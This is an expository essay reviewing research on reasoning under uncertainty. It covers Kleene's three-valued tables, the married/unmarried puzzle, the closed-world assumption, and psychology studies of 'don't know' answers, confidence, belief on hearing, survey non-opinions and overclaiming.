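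Kleene's tables give the common wrong answer, "unknown". "Jack is married and Anne is unmarried" has one true part and one unknown part, so it is unknown. "Anne is married and George is unmarried" is unknown for the same reason, and joining the two claims with "or" gives "unknown" again. The tables don't account for the fact that both claims depend on Anne. The first is true if she is unmarried and the second is true if she is married, so the joined claim is true either way.

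The psychologist Keith Stanovich reports in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that more than 80% of people answer the puzzle with "cannot be determined". *Visual representation of rational belief revision* (Mandel, 2014) reports that Toplak and Stanovich found in 2002 that most people also said they could not tell when given a variant of the puzzle.

In March 2016, Alex Bellos set the puzzle for readers of The Guardian, a much larger but less controlled test. More than 200,000 answered, having been warned in the headline that almost everyone gets it wrong. The consultancy Syntagm gives the results as 27.7% for "yes", 4.5% for "no" and 67.8% for "cannot be determined". About 86% of the readers who gave a definite answer correctly chose "yes", which suggests that most of them had worked it out rather than guessed. Readers chose whether to take part, so the percentages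 may not hold for people in general.

Syntagm also reports a version with coloured blocks, in which 44.1% answered correctly and 45.8% said they would need to know the colour of the middle block. The writer suggests that people are less inclined to reason abstractly about a person than about a block. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two puzzles had different respondents and worded the third option differently.

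Even mathematicians often get the puzzle wrong. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave it to 167 students at an Australian university and 30 research academics in the mathematical sciences. Correct answers came from 19% of first-year students on an introductory course, 48% of second-year advanced students and 53% of the academics. The other 47% of the academics all chose "cannot be determined", though all of them had solved the set's puzzle about lily pads that double in area each day. People who already reason this way may be more likely to stay in mathematics, so these figures don't show that studying it improves this kind of reasoning.

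Mandel's explanation is that people notice they are unsure whether Jack's look fits the description, and whether Anne's does, but don't realise they can still reach a definite conclusion. This would amount to using Kleene's tables and stopping there. Stanovich puts more weight on effort. He says "cannot be determined" is the easiest conclusion to draw, and most people can work through the cases when they know they have to, for instance because that option is missing. He adds that how likely people are to do so unprompted is only weakly related to intelligence.

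The two explanations are compatible, and Stanovich's shows a drawback of having an "unknown" class, since it gives people a respectable answer to settle on too early. Removing that option is not a good general remedy, because someone who guesses between "yes" and "no" will be right half the time, so part of any improvement may be luck. Removing it also implies that the question has an answer, which nobody can promise outside a puzzle. A better habit is to consider each way the missing fact could turn out, and to settle on "unknown" only if the answer changes. This helps with choices as well. A driver who would leave at seven whether or not the bridge is closed has no reason to wait for news of it. Mandel recommends drawing a tree with one branch for each possibility, which makes the answer to the Anne puzzle easy to see, although he does not test how much it helps.

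The "yes" establishes that some married person is looking at an unmarried one, but not which married person. If the question had been "Which married person is looking at an unmarried person?", the correct answer would have been "cannot be determined".

### How people combine uncertain parts

*The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables* (Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on how people judge compound claims with an uncertain part. French participants saw pictures of a chip that was square or round and black or white. In some pictures, a blur hid the shape, a filter hid the colour, or both. Participants judged whether sentences such as "the chip is square and black" were certainly true, certainly false, or neither true nor false. A similar experiment in Japan used round or pointed chips in red or blue.

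For "not", 48 of 54 participants gave Kleene's answers, and the other six differed on a single trial. For "and", the researchers included only people who had used the word normally when nothing was hidden, which was almost everyone. About 83% of the French group and 96% of the Japanese group matched Kleene's table with at most one difference. Another 13% of the French group fitted a left-to-right rule, under which an unknown first part makes the whole statement unknown even if the second part is false. If the shape was hidden and the chip was plainly white, these people tended to call "the chip is square and black" neither true nor false, rather than false.

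People had more trouble with "or". Of 101 French participants, 27 did not use it normally even when they could see everything, mostly because they treated it as "and". Among the other 74, 58% gave answers closest to Kleene's table, or about 43% of the whole group. A further 15% seemed to ignore whatever they couldn't see. If a chip is round and its colour is hidden, someone who reasons this way would call "the chip is square or black" certainly false, although the chip may well be black. This treats an unknown claim as false, which is the opposite of the mistake people make about Anne.

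The experiments also tested sentences with "if". In standard two-valued logic, "if the chip is round, then it is red" is true whenever the chip is not round. Only two of the 58 Japanese participants answered that way. The largest group, 22 people, judged the sentence true or false only when they could see that the chip was round, and otherwise chose "neither". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had described this pattern using bets. A bet that the chip is red if it is round is called off when the chip turns out to be pointed, and nobody wins.

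Baratgin and colleagues conclude that de Finetti's system, which shares Kleene's rules for "not", "and" and "or", best approximates how people use these words. The evidence is good for "not" and "and" but weaker for "or". It comes from claims about the shape and colour of chips. A chip's colour can't be inferred from its shape, and Kleene's tables are correct for unrelated claims, so most participants were reasoning well. The experiments did not include a sentence such as "the chip is square or not square", where following the tables would have been a mistake.

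The claim that people are never ignorant of trivial truths such as "p or not p" may be too generous, at least to the young. Osherson and Markman, in *Language and the ability to evaluate contradictions and tautologies*, found that children had difficulty judging both "p or not p" and "p and not p". They suggest that part of the difficulty is that these sentences are true or false because of their form, so looking at the world doesn't help. Adults who readily accept "Anne is married or she isn't" still fail to use it when the puzzle requires it.

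### Treating what is not listed as false

Reasoning by cases can leave many cases open, and the closed-world assumption is a common shortcut that removes most of them. It counts a claim as false unless the database lists it as true. Under the open-world assumption, a claim missing from the database is unknown. Suppose a database could list ten unrelated claims and lists three. Under the open-world assumption, there are 128 possible combinations of true and false for the other seven. The closed-world assumption keeps only the combination in which all seven are false.

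Assuming that anything unlisted is false is safe for a flight timetable. The airline decides which flights to run and publishes all of them, so a traveller who finds no three o'clock flight to Oslo can conclude that the airline doesn't schedule one. Without the assumption, the timetable would have to list every flight that doesn't exist. The assumption only covers flights the timetable is meant to include, so it doesn't rule out a charter flight or a flight by another airline.

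If a patient's allergy record doesn't mention penicillin, the patient may not be allergic, or nobody may have asked, or the reaction may have happened at another hospital. A doctor who reads the gap as "not allergic" is making an argument from ignorance without checking how thoroughly anyone looked for an allergy, and the patient could die if given penicillin. Staff can avoid this by recording "asked, none known" with a date, and treating a blank as unknown.

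A record can be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. A hospital pharmacy's list of the drugs it has dispensed to a patient should include all of them, so if a drug is not on the list, the pharmacy did not supply it. But the patient may still be taking it, having bought it in a shop.

The closed-world assumption can even contradict what the record contains. Suppose a patient had a severe reaction during an operation, and the surgeon noted that either the antibiotic or the latex gloves caused it. Nobody knows which, so neither is on the allergy list. Under the closed-world assumption, the patient is allergic to neither, which contradicts the surgeon's note. A doctor who instead considers both possibilities will avoid the antibiotic and latex until tests show which one caused the reaction.

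## How people recognise that they do not know

A gap in a person's memory, like a blank in an allergy record, can mean more than one thing. If a driver can't remember hearing that a bridge is closed, the bridge may be open, or she may never have been told. Before she can answer "I don't know", she has to search her memory and judge whether what she finds is enough to answer the question.

### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

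In 1981 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed that people recognise that they don't know something in two stages. A person first searches memory for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they quickly answer "don't know". Otherwise, they check whether what they found settles the question, and if it doesn't, they answer "don't know" more slowly.

Hampton and colleagues repeat two of Glucksberg and McCloskey's examples. People asked in 1981 whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush could say at once that they didn't know, because they had heard nothing about it. Someone asked whether Kiev is in Ukraine might have had to go through several half-remembered facts before giving up. Glucksberg and McCloskey also found that people took longer to answer "don't know" after learning facts that were relevant to the question but didn't answer it.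 So a driver who has heard that engineers inspected the bridge last week will probably be slower to realise that she doesn't know whether it is closed. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to questions about stories.

When people find no memory of an event, they sometimes conclude that it didn't happen, rather than that they don't know. Most people asked if they ever shook hands with Richard Nixon will confidently say no, reasoning that they would remember it if they had. This is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how likely the event was to leave a memory. It works for meeting a president but not for wearing a blue shirt on a particular day in 2004. Similarly, "if the bridge were closed, I would have heard" is a good argument from a driver who listens to the traffic report every morning, but not from one who got back from holiday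 last night.

The search can also mislead people when the question is familiar. *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, by Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, reports seven experiments. In the first, Polish students rated how pleasant various words were, then studied pairs of words, half of which began with a word they had just rated. In the test, they saw the first word of each pair and had to pick its partner from three options or answer "don't know". They chose "don't know" for 30% of the ordinary pairs but only 24% of the pairs that began with a rated word. Rating a word had taught them nothing about its partner, and the answers they gave were right 82% of the time in both cases. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a driver who keeps seeing the bridge's name in headlines may come to feel that she knows whether it is open.

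### Withholding an answer

Often a possible answer comes to mind, and the person has to decide whether it is good enough to give. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of this decision. The person takes the best answer they can find, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if that probability is above a minimum level. The minimum depends on what they stand to gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. In this model, "I don't know" can mean "my best answer isn't good enough" as well as "I have no answer".

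Withholding doubtful answers makes a person's report more accurate but less complete. Suppose five people were at the scene of a crime and a witness correctly names three of them. She has named 60% of the people there, and all her answers are correct. If she also names someone who wasn't there, she has still named 60% of the people who were, but only 75% of her answers are correct.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated how this trade-off changes as the minimum rises. In a version with round numbers, a witness has an answer to each of 110 questions. She is 0% confident in ten of them, 10% confident in another ten, and so on up to 100%. She is perfectly calibrated, so seven of the ten answers she holds with 70% confidence are right.

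| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (must answer) | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| 50% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 90% |

Setting a minimum of 50% improves her accuracy by 25 points but loses her ten right answers. Raising it to 80% adds only another 15 points and loses her 18 more right answers, because she now withholds answers that were probably right.

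To know which answers to withhold, a witness needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, an ability that psychologists call resolution. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a witness who is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

The researchers then tested the model with 71 students at the University of Haifa. The students answered 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. About half had to produce each answer themselves, and the rest chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer everything, guessing if necessary, and state their confidence. In the second they took the same test but could leave questions blank. These are the results for students who stood to gain as much from a right answer as they would lose from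 a wrong one:

| | Produced answers | Chose from five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when they had to answer* | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy when they could withhold | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions when they could withhold | 38.0% | 47.3% |

*This row also includes students who later faced a larger penalty for errors.

For a student who produced their own answers, this means going from roughly 28 right and 32 wrong to 23 right and 7 wrong, giving up about five right answers to remove about 25 wrong ones.

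As the model predicts, the students relied heavily on confidence when deciding whether to answer. Their confidence averaged 89% in the answers they gave and 29% in those they withheld. Among students who produced their own answers, the correlation between confidence and giving an answer was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, while the correlation between confidence and being right was 0.87. Among those choosing from five options, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68. Students therefore trusted their confidence more than its accuracy justified, especially in the multiple-choice test, presumably because they had nothing better to go on.

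### Deciding when to give up

Koriat and Goldsmith's model leaves out time. Someone who is only 40% confident can keep thinking, and may do better or may waste ten minutes. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, proposes that people use three rules to decide when to stop. They submit an answer once their confidence reaches a threshold, which on many tasks falls the longer they think. They also have a time limit, after which they submit the best answer they have. They opt out if their confidence is below a second, lower threshold, which doesn't change over time.

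Ackerman tested this in three experiments with 596 people in total, one of them a new analysis of older data. In two experiments people completed analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to…", and in the third they answered general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, and then most of them could submit it or opt out. With the analogies, people were less confident in the answers they submitted when they had taken longer, but their confidence in the answers they opted out of showed no such trend. Labelling the button "I don't know" or "Better skip it" did not affect how often people opted out of analogies.

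People's average confidence when they opted out was stable over time, but it ranged from about 30% to 47% across groups. The evidence for stability over time is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. In most of the analogy groups, people opted out of only about 13% of roughly 30 problems, so a typical person gave about four data points for detecting a trend. The general-knowledge experiment is more convincing, because people who could answer "don't know" did so for about 40% of the questions and still showed no trend. When Ackerman combined all the experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation between time and confidence ran from −0.20 to 0.30, so a modest correlation is still possible.

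People had to produce an answer before they could opt out, so the experiments mostly concern Glucksberg and McCloskey's slow "don't know". Even so, one group working on analogies took longer to opt out than to submit an answer (an average of 17.3 seconds against 11.9), while one group answering general-knowledge questions opted out faster than they submitted (16.8 seconds against 20.1). This may be because a puzzle always gives people something to work on, whereas they may find nothing in memory when asked about a fact.

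When people did opt out, they usually chose well. In the first experiment, only 30% to 37% of the answers they opted out of would have been right, compared with 74% to 77% of those they submitted. But Ackerman thinks that people opt out too rarely, if anything, and cites two results she published in 2014. In one task, people had to find a word that makes a phrase with each of three given words. They answered "I don't know" about 25% of the time, yet only 55% of the answers they submitted were right. On a test of misleading maths and logic puzzles, people answered "I don't know" only 7% of the time, and about 35% of their submitted answers were right.

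These figures show a limit of offering a "don't know" option. People typically stay confident in their wrong answers to misleading puzzles, and they won't opt out of a question they think they have answered correctly. The figures don't prove that people opted out too rarely, though, because an answer with a 35% chance of being right can be worth giving if mistakes do little harm.

### Whether "unsure" lasts

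Someone who doesn't know a fact this week should still not know it next week unless they have since found out. Hampton and colleagues used this idea when they asked students to judge the same statements twice. Offering a "not sure" option made the students' answers more consistent for general knowledge, such as whether Adidas produces more shoes than Reebok, but not for category statements or autobiographical ones. For the autobiographical statements, consistency was 88% without the option and 86% with it.

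The researchers measured consistency by counting how often students stayed on the same side of the line between "sure it's true" and everything else, doing the same for "sure it's false", and averaging the results. Comparing the percentage of unchanged answers would have been unfair, because students with three options have more ways to change their answer than students with two.

A "not sure" option doesn't help with every kind of statement, which is surprising because people could use it for all their doubtful cases and keep "true" and "false" for those they will never change their minds about. The proposed explanation is that people judge categories by comparing a score with a threshold.

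Suppose a student scores foods from 0 to 100 by how much like a fruit each seems, and her scores shift by up to five points from one week to the next. If she can answer only "true" or "false", she needs one threshold, say 50, and she may change her answer for foods that score between 45 and 55. If she can also answer "not sure", she needs two thresholds, say 30 and 70. An olive at 50 is now safely "not sure", but a coconut that scored 68 last week may score 72 this week and move from "not sure" to "true". If the foods are spread evenly along the scale, as many score near 70 as near 50, so deciding what is *definitely* a fruit is no easier than deciding what is a fruit.

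Hampton and colleagues compare this to juries. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury only has to decide which side has the better case. The criminal standard is higher, but jurors don't find it any easier to tell whether the evidence meets it.

The problem doesn't always arise with general knowledge, because people may have nothing in memory to score. A student who has never heard anything about shoe production finds nothing in memory this week or next, so she answers "not sure" both times. If she could only choose "true" or "false", she would have to guess, and might guess differently the second time. But she always has something to go on when she thinks about olives or her own past. If she can't remember ever being on a bus that broke down, she will probably answer "false" rather than "not sure", for the same reason that people are confident they never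 met Nixon.

The team's other experiments mostly support this explanation. In the larger category experiment, consistency was 83.2% with two options and 83.6% with three. Students gave exactly the same answer 74% of the time with three options and 83% with two, which makes sense if the third option gave them two thresholds to cross instead of one. A third experiment gave 44 students new statements about general knowledge, their ethical beliefs and their ambitions. Only their answers about general knowledge became more consistent. Students repeated 91% of their "unsure" answers about general knowledge, but only 58% of those about ethical beliefs and 77% of those about ambitions.

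In the last experiment, 40 students judged statements by choosing from four answers, ranging from "100% sure it's true" to "100% sure it's false". For general knowledge, they were more consistent about whether they were sure than about whether a statement was true or false. This was not the case for statements about categories or about their own likes and dislikes.

Within a week or two, some students went from being 100% sure a statement was true to being 100% sure it was false, or the reverse. This happened in 4% to 7% of cases for category statements and 1% to 3% for general knowledge.

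The scoring may favour rare answers, because students who hardly ever choose "sure it's true" will nearly always stay on the other side of that line. The researchers adjusted for this in the third experiment, and the advantage for general knowledge remained. They are less sure about the results for personal statements, because they had no systematic way of choosing the statements and tested each kind only once.

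They also don't settle on what makes the difference. Their explanation implies that people will give a stable "unsure" to any category statement they know nothing about, such as whether euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal. But they also suggest that the dividing line is between objective facts and personal matters, and mention two unpublished studies in which an "unsure" option helped, one on the meanings of unfamiliar words and the other on the events in a short video. People who have watched a video usually remember something relevant, so an empty memory can't be the full explanation.

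This means that when people sort claims, "I know nothing about this" is a fairly dependable judgment, while "I know something about this, but not enough" is less dependable and may be worth checking again after a few days.

### Being certain and wrong

People who are certain of an answer have no reason to withhold it. Hampton and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which found that people were wrong about 10% of the time when they said they were 100% certain of an answer. If the same is true of people sorting claims, they will misclassify about one in ten of the claims they are certain of.

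This kind of certainty is not rare. The students who produced their own answers for Koriat and Goldsmith were 100% confident in 618 of about 2,160 answers. Overall, their confidence averaged 50% and 47% of their answers were right, so they were only slightly overconfident. But an average can hide mistakes at the extremes, because too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little in others.

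Ackerman found a similar kind of gap among people who had to submit every answer. On the analogies, they were 75% confident on average and got 66% right. On general knowledge, they were 50% confident and got 46% right. These averages include hesitant answers, so we can't use them to confirm the 10% error rate for answers people were certain of. That rate probably also depends on the questions. Quiz questions are often hard or misleading, and people who are certain of their own address are surely wrong much less than 10% of the time.

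Expertise only partly helps people recognise what they do not know. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers. On one measure of resolution (how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones), they scored about as low as the nonexperts.

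It may seem odd that experts can be less overconfident overall and yet no less confident in their mistakes. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Expert | Nonexpert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 70% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 86% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | 15 points |

The expert's overconfidence is smaller because she gets more answers right, but when she is wrong she is more confident than the nonexpert. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, gives this explanation in its summary of the real results. So it is reasonable to trust an expert's answers more than a nonexpert's, but an expert who is wrong may not sound any less sure.

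Experts do seem to be better at recognising when they have no knowledge at all. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that true experts were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have, while people who merely considered themselves experts were more likely to. This is compatible with Han and Dunning's result, because noticing that you have no answer is a different task from noticing that your answer is wrong.

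*I know that I know* (2023) found that people's confidence did not always track their accuracy. It reanalysed data from 48 people who had listened to or watched streams of syllables, sounds or images containing repeated three-part sequences. They then judged whether various sequences had appeared and rated their confidence. For sequences that had appeared, they were more confident when they were right, but for those that had not, they were usually more confident when they were wrong.

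Much of this has a simpler explanation. People tend to be more confident when they answer "yes" than when they answer "no", and "yes" is the wrong answer for a sequence that never appeared. The same article also compared "yes" answers only with other "yes" answers, and "no" answers only with other "no" answers. In three of the four sets of material, people were more confident when they were right, though in one of those three this was true only of their "yes" answers. So people seem to have some sense of when a "no" is right, but it is weaker and less consistent.

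### When children learn to report ignorance

Very young children can say that they don't know something, but only in easy cases. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner tested 92 Austrian children, most aged between three and seven. In one task, the experimenter hid a toy in a box without showing it to the child, then asked whether the child knew which toy was inside. Children of every age said no in 80% to 100% of trials.

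In another task, the experimenter showed the child two toys and then hid one of them in the box behind a screen. The child had no way of knowing which toy was in the box, but many of the younger children claimed to know.

| Age | Admitted ignorance, no toys shown | Admitted ignorance, two toys shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and under | 97% | 22% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% |
| 5 | 80% | 35% |
| 6 | 95% | 93% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% |

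The younger children meant it when they said they knew. The experimenter asked those who claimed to know whether they really knew or were only guessing, and only 5 of the 45 children under six ever admitted to guessing. They also rarely claimed to know when they had seen no toys, so they weren't just inclined to answer "yes".

The researchers considered whether children claim to know when the risk of being wrong seems low, as it may with only two toys, or whenever a plausible answer comes easily to mind. To find out, they showed another 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before hiding one. A guess among ten toys will be wrong 90% of the time, so children who were judging the risk should have admitted ignorance more often as the number of toys increased. They did not, which suggests that they were relying on how easily an answer came to mind. Adults who answer "don't know" less often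 because a question looks familiar may be making a milder version of the same mistake.

However, children may notice their ignorance before they can report it. In *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues gave 36 German three- and four-year-olds similar tasks, but first asked whether they wanted to tell a man called Max what was in the box. The children agreed to tell him in 63% of trials when they knew which toy it was, 47% when they had seen two possible toys, and 33% when they had seen none. They did worse when the experimenter later asked them directly whether they knew than in the task with Max, but only in the trials with two possible toys.

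The children also declined to tell Max in more than a third of the trials in which they knew the answer, so declining was not always a sign of ignorance. Some may have been shy, or happy to let the experimenter do it. But they declined more often the less they had seen, which shyness alone would not explain.

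## What leads people to answer when they do not know

The children in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could decline to tell Max what was in the box without penalty. Adults often have more reason to answer. A form may offer only "yes" and "no", an interviewer may be waiting for an opinion, or an exam may give no more credit for a blank than for a wrong answer. Some psychologists think people also feel pressure to answer because they believe whatever they understand unless they make the effort to reject it.

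### Belief on hearing

This last idea goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. René Descartes, by contrast, thought that people can understand a statement first and decide afterwards whether to believe it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two views to two libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a blue tag on nonfiction and a red tag on fiction, so a book without a tag is clearly unread. In Spinoza's library, the librarian tags only the fiction. This saves work, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until somebody reads it. If people's minds work like the second library, every claim starts out as "true", and it takes effort to move it to "false" or "unknown".

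Both librarians give the same answers once they have finished tagging, so the researchers tested what happens when people are interrupted before they finish. They showed 35 students statements that supposedly translated words from the Hopi language, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". The words were invented, so the students could not judge the statements for themselves. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen for three seconds. Sometimes a tone sounded while the word was showing, and the students had to press a button as quickly as they could. Later they had to say which statements were true.

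| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption hurt the students' memory for false statements but not for true ones, as Spinoza's view predicts. A second experiment, with smiling faces that were supposedly sincere or insincere, had a similar result. Telling the students that a smile was false before they saw it had the same effect as telling them afterward, so a warning did not seem to protect them.

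Gilbert and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the interrupted students had missed the word "false" and were guessing. When students mistook a new statement for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they did not seem inclined to guess "true". They also took no longer over their mistakes about interrupted statements than over their other mistakes, though being unsure might have slowed them down.

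The first reply is weak because remembering a statement but forgetting whether it was true is different from never having seen it. Besides "true" and "false", the students had one button for statements they had never seen and another for statements that had come without any information about their truth. They had no button for "unsure", so a student who had seen "true" or "false" and forgotten which could not report that. Each student also had only two interrupted statements of each kind, so the percentages in the second column rest on few answers.

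Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, tested the objection by letting people say they were unsure. Participants had to answer as soon as a statement began, and update their answer whenever they changed their mind. When they could choose only "true" or "false", they leaned towards "true" at first, as Gilbert would expect. When they could also choose "unsure", this early lean disappeared. If people automatically believed what they heard, adding that option should not have made any difference.

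That experiment hurried people but did not distract them, so Street and Kingstone (2016) used the tone again in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*. They showed students silent eight-second clips of people talking about acquaintances, each followed by the word "truth" or "lie". Later, the students looked at a photograph of each speaker and tried to recall which word had followed the clip. Students who had to choose between the two answered "truth" 56% of the time when the tone had interrupted them and 47% when it had not. Other students could also answer "unsure", which they did about 10% of the time. Of their remaining answers, 51% were "truth" after an interruption and 48% without one, a difference small enough to be chance. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small bias, but it suggests that most of the original effect came from forced choice.

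Street and Kingstone think people who are unsure but have to answer will guess according to the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is usually a sensible guess. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to err toward "false".

Guessing can make it look as if people remember truths better than falsehoods when they remember both equally well. Suppose someone reads 100 statements labeled true and 100 labeled false, and later remembers the labels for 40 of each. For the rest, she guesses "true" 70% of the time. She will correctly identify 82 of the true statements (40 remembered and 42 guessed) but only 58 of the false ones (40 remembered and 18 guessed).

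Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes their experiments. In one, participants learned whether obscure trivia statements were true, and interruptions damaged their memory for both "true" and "false" labels. The other used invented translations like Gilbert's, and the raw answers matched his results. But after the model removed the guesses, interruptions had harmed only memory for "true", the opposite of what Spinoza's view predicts. Interrupted participants were also more likely to guess "true". The researchers suggest that people store whichever labels are worth remembering. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, for example, is less useful than learning that it is one, because the word could still mean almost anything else.

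The guesses also depend on what people expect. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people claims about fictitious products, and labelled most of them true for one group and most of them false for the other. Participants who thought a claim had been labelled but had forgotten the label guessed "true" 66% to 73% of the time in the first group and 26% to 28% in the second. Both groups remembered true and false labels about equally well. The plausibility of a claim matters too. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated Gilbert's experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than true for false when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible.

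Gilbert's view still has defenders, including Mandelbaum (2014), who argues that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false. Defenders can also say that the students who pressed "unsure" had briefly believed the statement and then corrected themselves. Street and Kingstone answer that if button presses can't show what people believe, Gilbert's experiments aren't evidence for his view either.

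The results of a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone are harder to explain as a forced choice between "true" and "false". Students read crime reports in which the false statements were in red, then recommended a prison sentence. Students who were distracted by having to search for digits on the screen as they read recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. For undistracted students, the gap was only about a year. But a student who couldn't remember which details were false still had to name a number of years, and might reasonably have given the doubtful details some weight.

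The evidence as a whole supports Descartes's view that people can hold a claim in mind without believing it. Gilbert's experiments still matter for sorting claims, because they show how easily a distracted person forgets that a claim was labelled false. Someone who hears "there's a rumour that the bridge is closed, but it's wrong" while changing lanes may remember only "the bridge is closed". If later asked whether it is closed, she may well guess yes.

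### Opinions on a law that does not exist

Survey interviewers have found that many people will give an opinion on something that doesn't exist. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such law, but about a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked other respondents whether they had an opinion on the matter, only about one in ten or fewer gave one.

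The *Washington Post* repeated the question in 1995, to mark the twentieth anniversary of the imaginary law. This time 43% gave an opinion, with 24% for repeal and 19% against.

Some of these people were probably answering in good faith. In conversation, people assume that a question makes sense, and an interviewer who mentions a 1975 law implies that it exists. A respondent who has never heard of the law may guess what it is about and answer on that basis. For example, someone who distrusts the government might favour repealing any law called the Public Affairs Act. That answer reflects the respondent's general attitudes rather than an opinion of the law, so a pollster would be wrong to report that a quarter of the public wants the act repealed.

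When the issue is real, the filter seems to remove meaningful answers along with empty ones. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues published an analysis of nine experiments in three household surveys, in which some respondents could choose "no opinion" and others could not. People's opinions were about as consistent over time whether or not the survey had offered the option. If the option had removed only empty answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent.

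The researchers also found that people with less education and those who had put little effort into the interview were more likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often for questions near the end, and when they answered in secret rather than aloud. This suggests that many respondents chose it to avoid thinking, and that some of them had real opinions that the survey missed.

These results are compatible with Bishop's. Nobody can have a considered opinion on an imaginary law, so every answer the filter removes is a bad one. Most people have some relevant views on a real issue such as the level of income tax, so a filter that gives them an easy way to avoid answering will also remove useful answers. Stanovich made a similar point about the option "cannot be determined" in the puzzle of Jack, Anne and George.

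A survey can reduce both problems by asking separately what people have heard about an issue and which way they lean. A pollster learns more from "never heard of it, but I'd probably repeal it" than from either "repeal" or "no opinion".

Krosnick's findings concern opinions, though, and a missing opinion differs from a missing fact. Somebody may form an opinion about income tax by thinking about it for a minute, but a driver can't find out whether a bridge is closed just by thinking, unless she already has some evidence to reason from.

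### Feeling like an expert

People sometimes claim to know technical terms they don't know, even when they could answer "never heard of it". Psychologists call this overclaiming. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning published experiments on who is most likely to do it. In the first, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented.

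The more people thought they knew about finance in general, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. The researchers found the same pattern in other subjects, such as biology, where the invented terms included "meta-toxins" and "retroplex".

Most of the people who saw themselves as experts and claimed to know invented terms probably believed what they said. When the researchers told some participants in advance that the list would contain invented terms, those who saw themselves as experts still claimed more knowledge of them than others did. If they had been trying to impress the researchers, the warning should have put them off, since they would look foolish for claiming to know a term that didn't exist.

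People who know more about finance may also have more half-relevant facts to mislead them. "Fixed-rate deduction" sounds like a mixture of a fixed-rate mortgage and a tax deduction, and a person who has never heard of either has nothing to confuse it with. To check this, the researchers tested people's financial knowledge. Among people with the same score, those who thought of themselves as knowledgeable still overclaimed more.

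The best evidence that feeling like an expert itself leads people to claim knowledge they lack comes from an experiment on geography. Some participants first took an easy quiz about well-known American places, some took a hard quiz about obscure ones, and others took none. The easy quiz taught participants little, but it made them think they knew more about geography. Those who took it were then more likely than the others to say that they knew of places that don't exist, such as Monroe, Montana.

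This suggests that people judge whether they know something partly by whether they are the sort of person who would know it. This shortcut is often reasonable, since an accountant who half-recognises a tax term has probably come across it. It fails when there is nothing to recognise, and it fails more often for people who overrate themselves. Real experts seem to make this mistake less often, as the same three researchers found in their 2024 work.

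The results don't show that self-declared experts would act on their imaginary knowledge. Participants rated each term on a scale, and someone who chose a point slightly above "never heard of it" may have meant only that the term sounded familiar. Asking them what the term means would be a stricter test. People sorting their own claims can easily use the same test, because someone who can't explain what a fixed-rate deduction is has good reason to doubt that they know.

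### Exams and the price of a wrong answer

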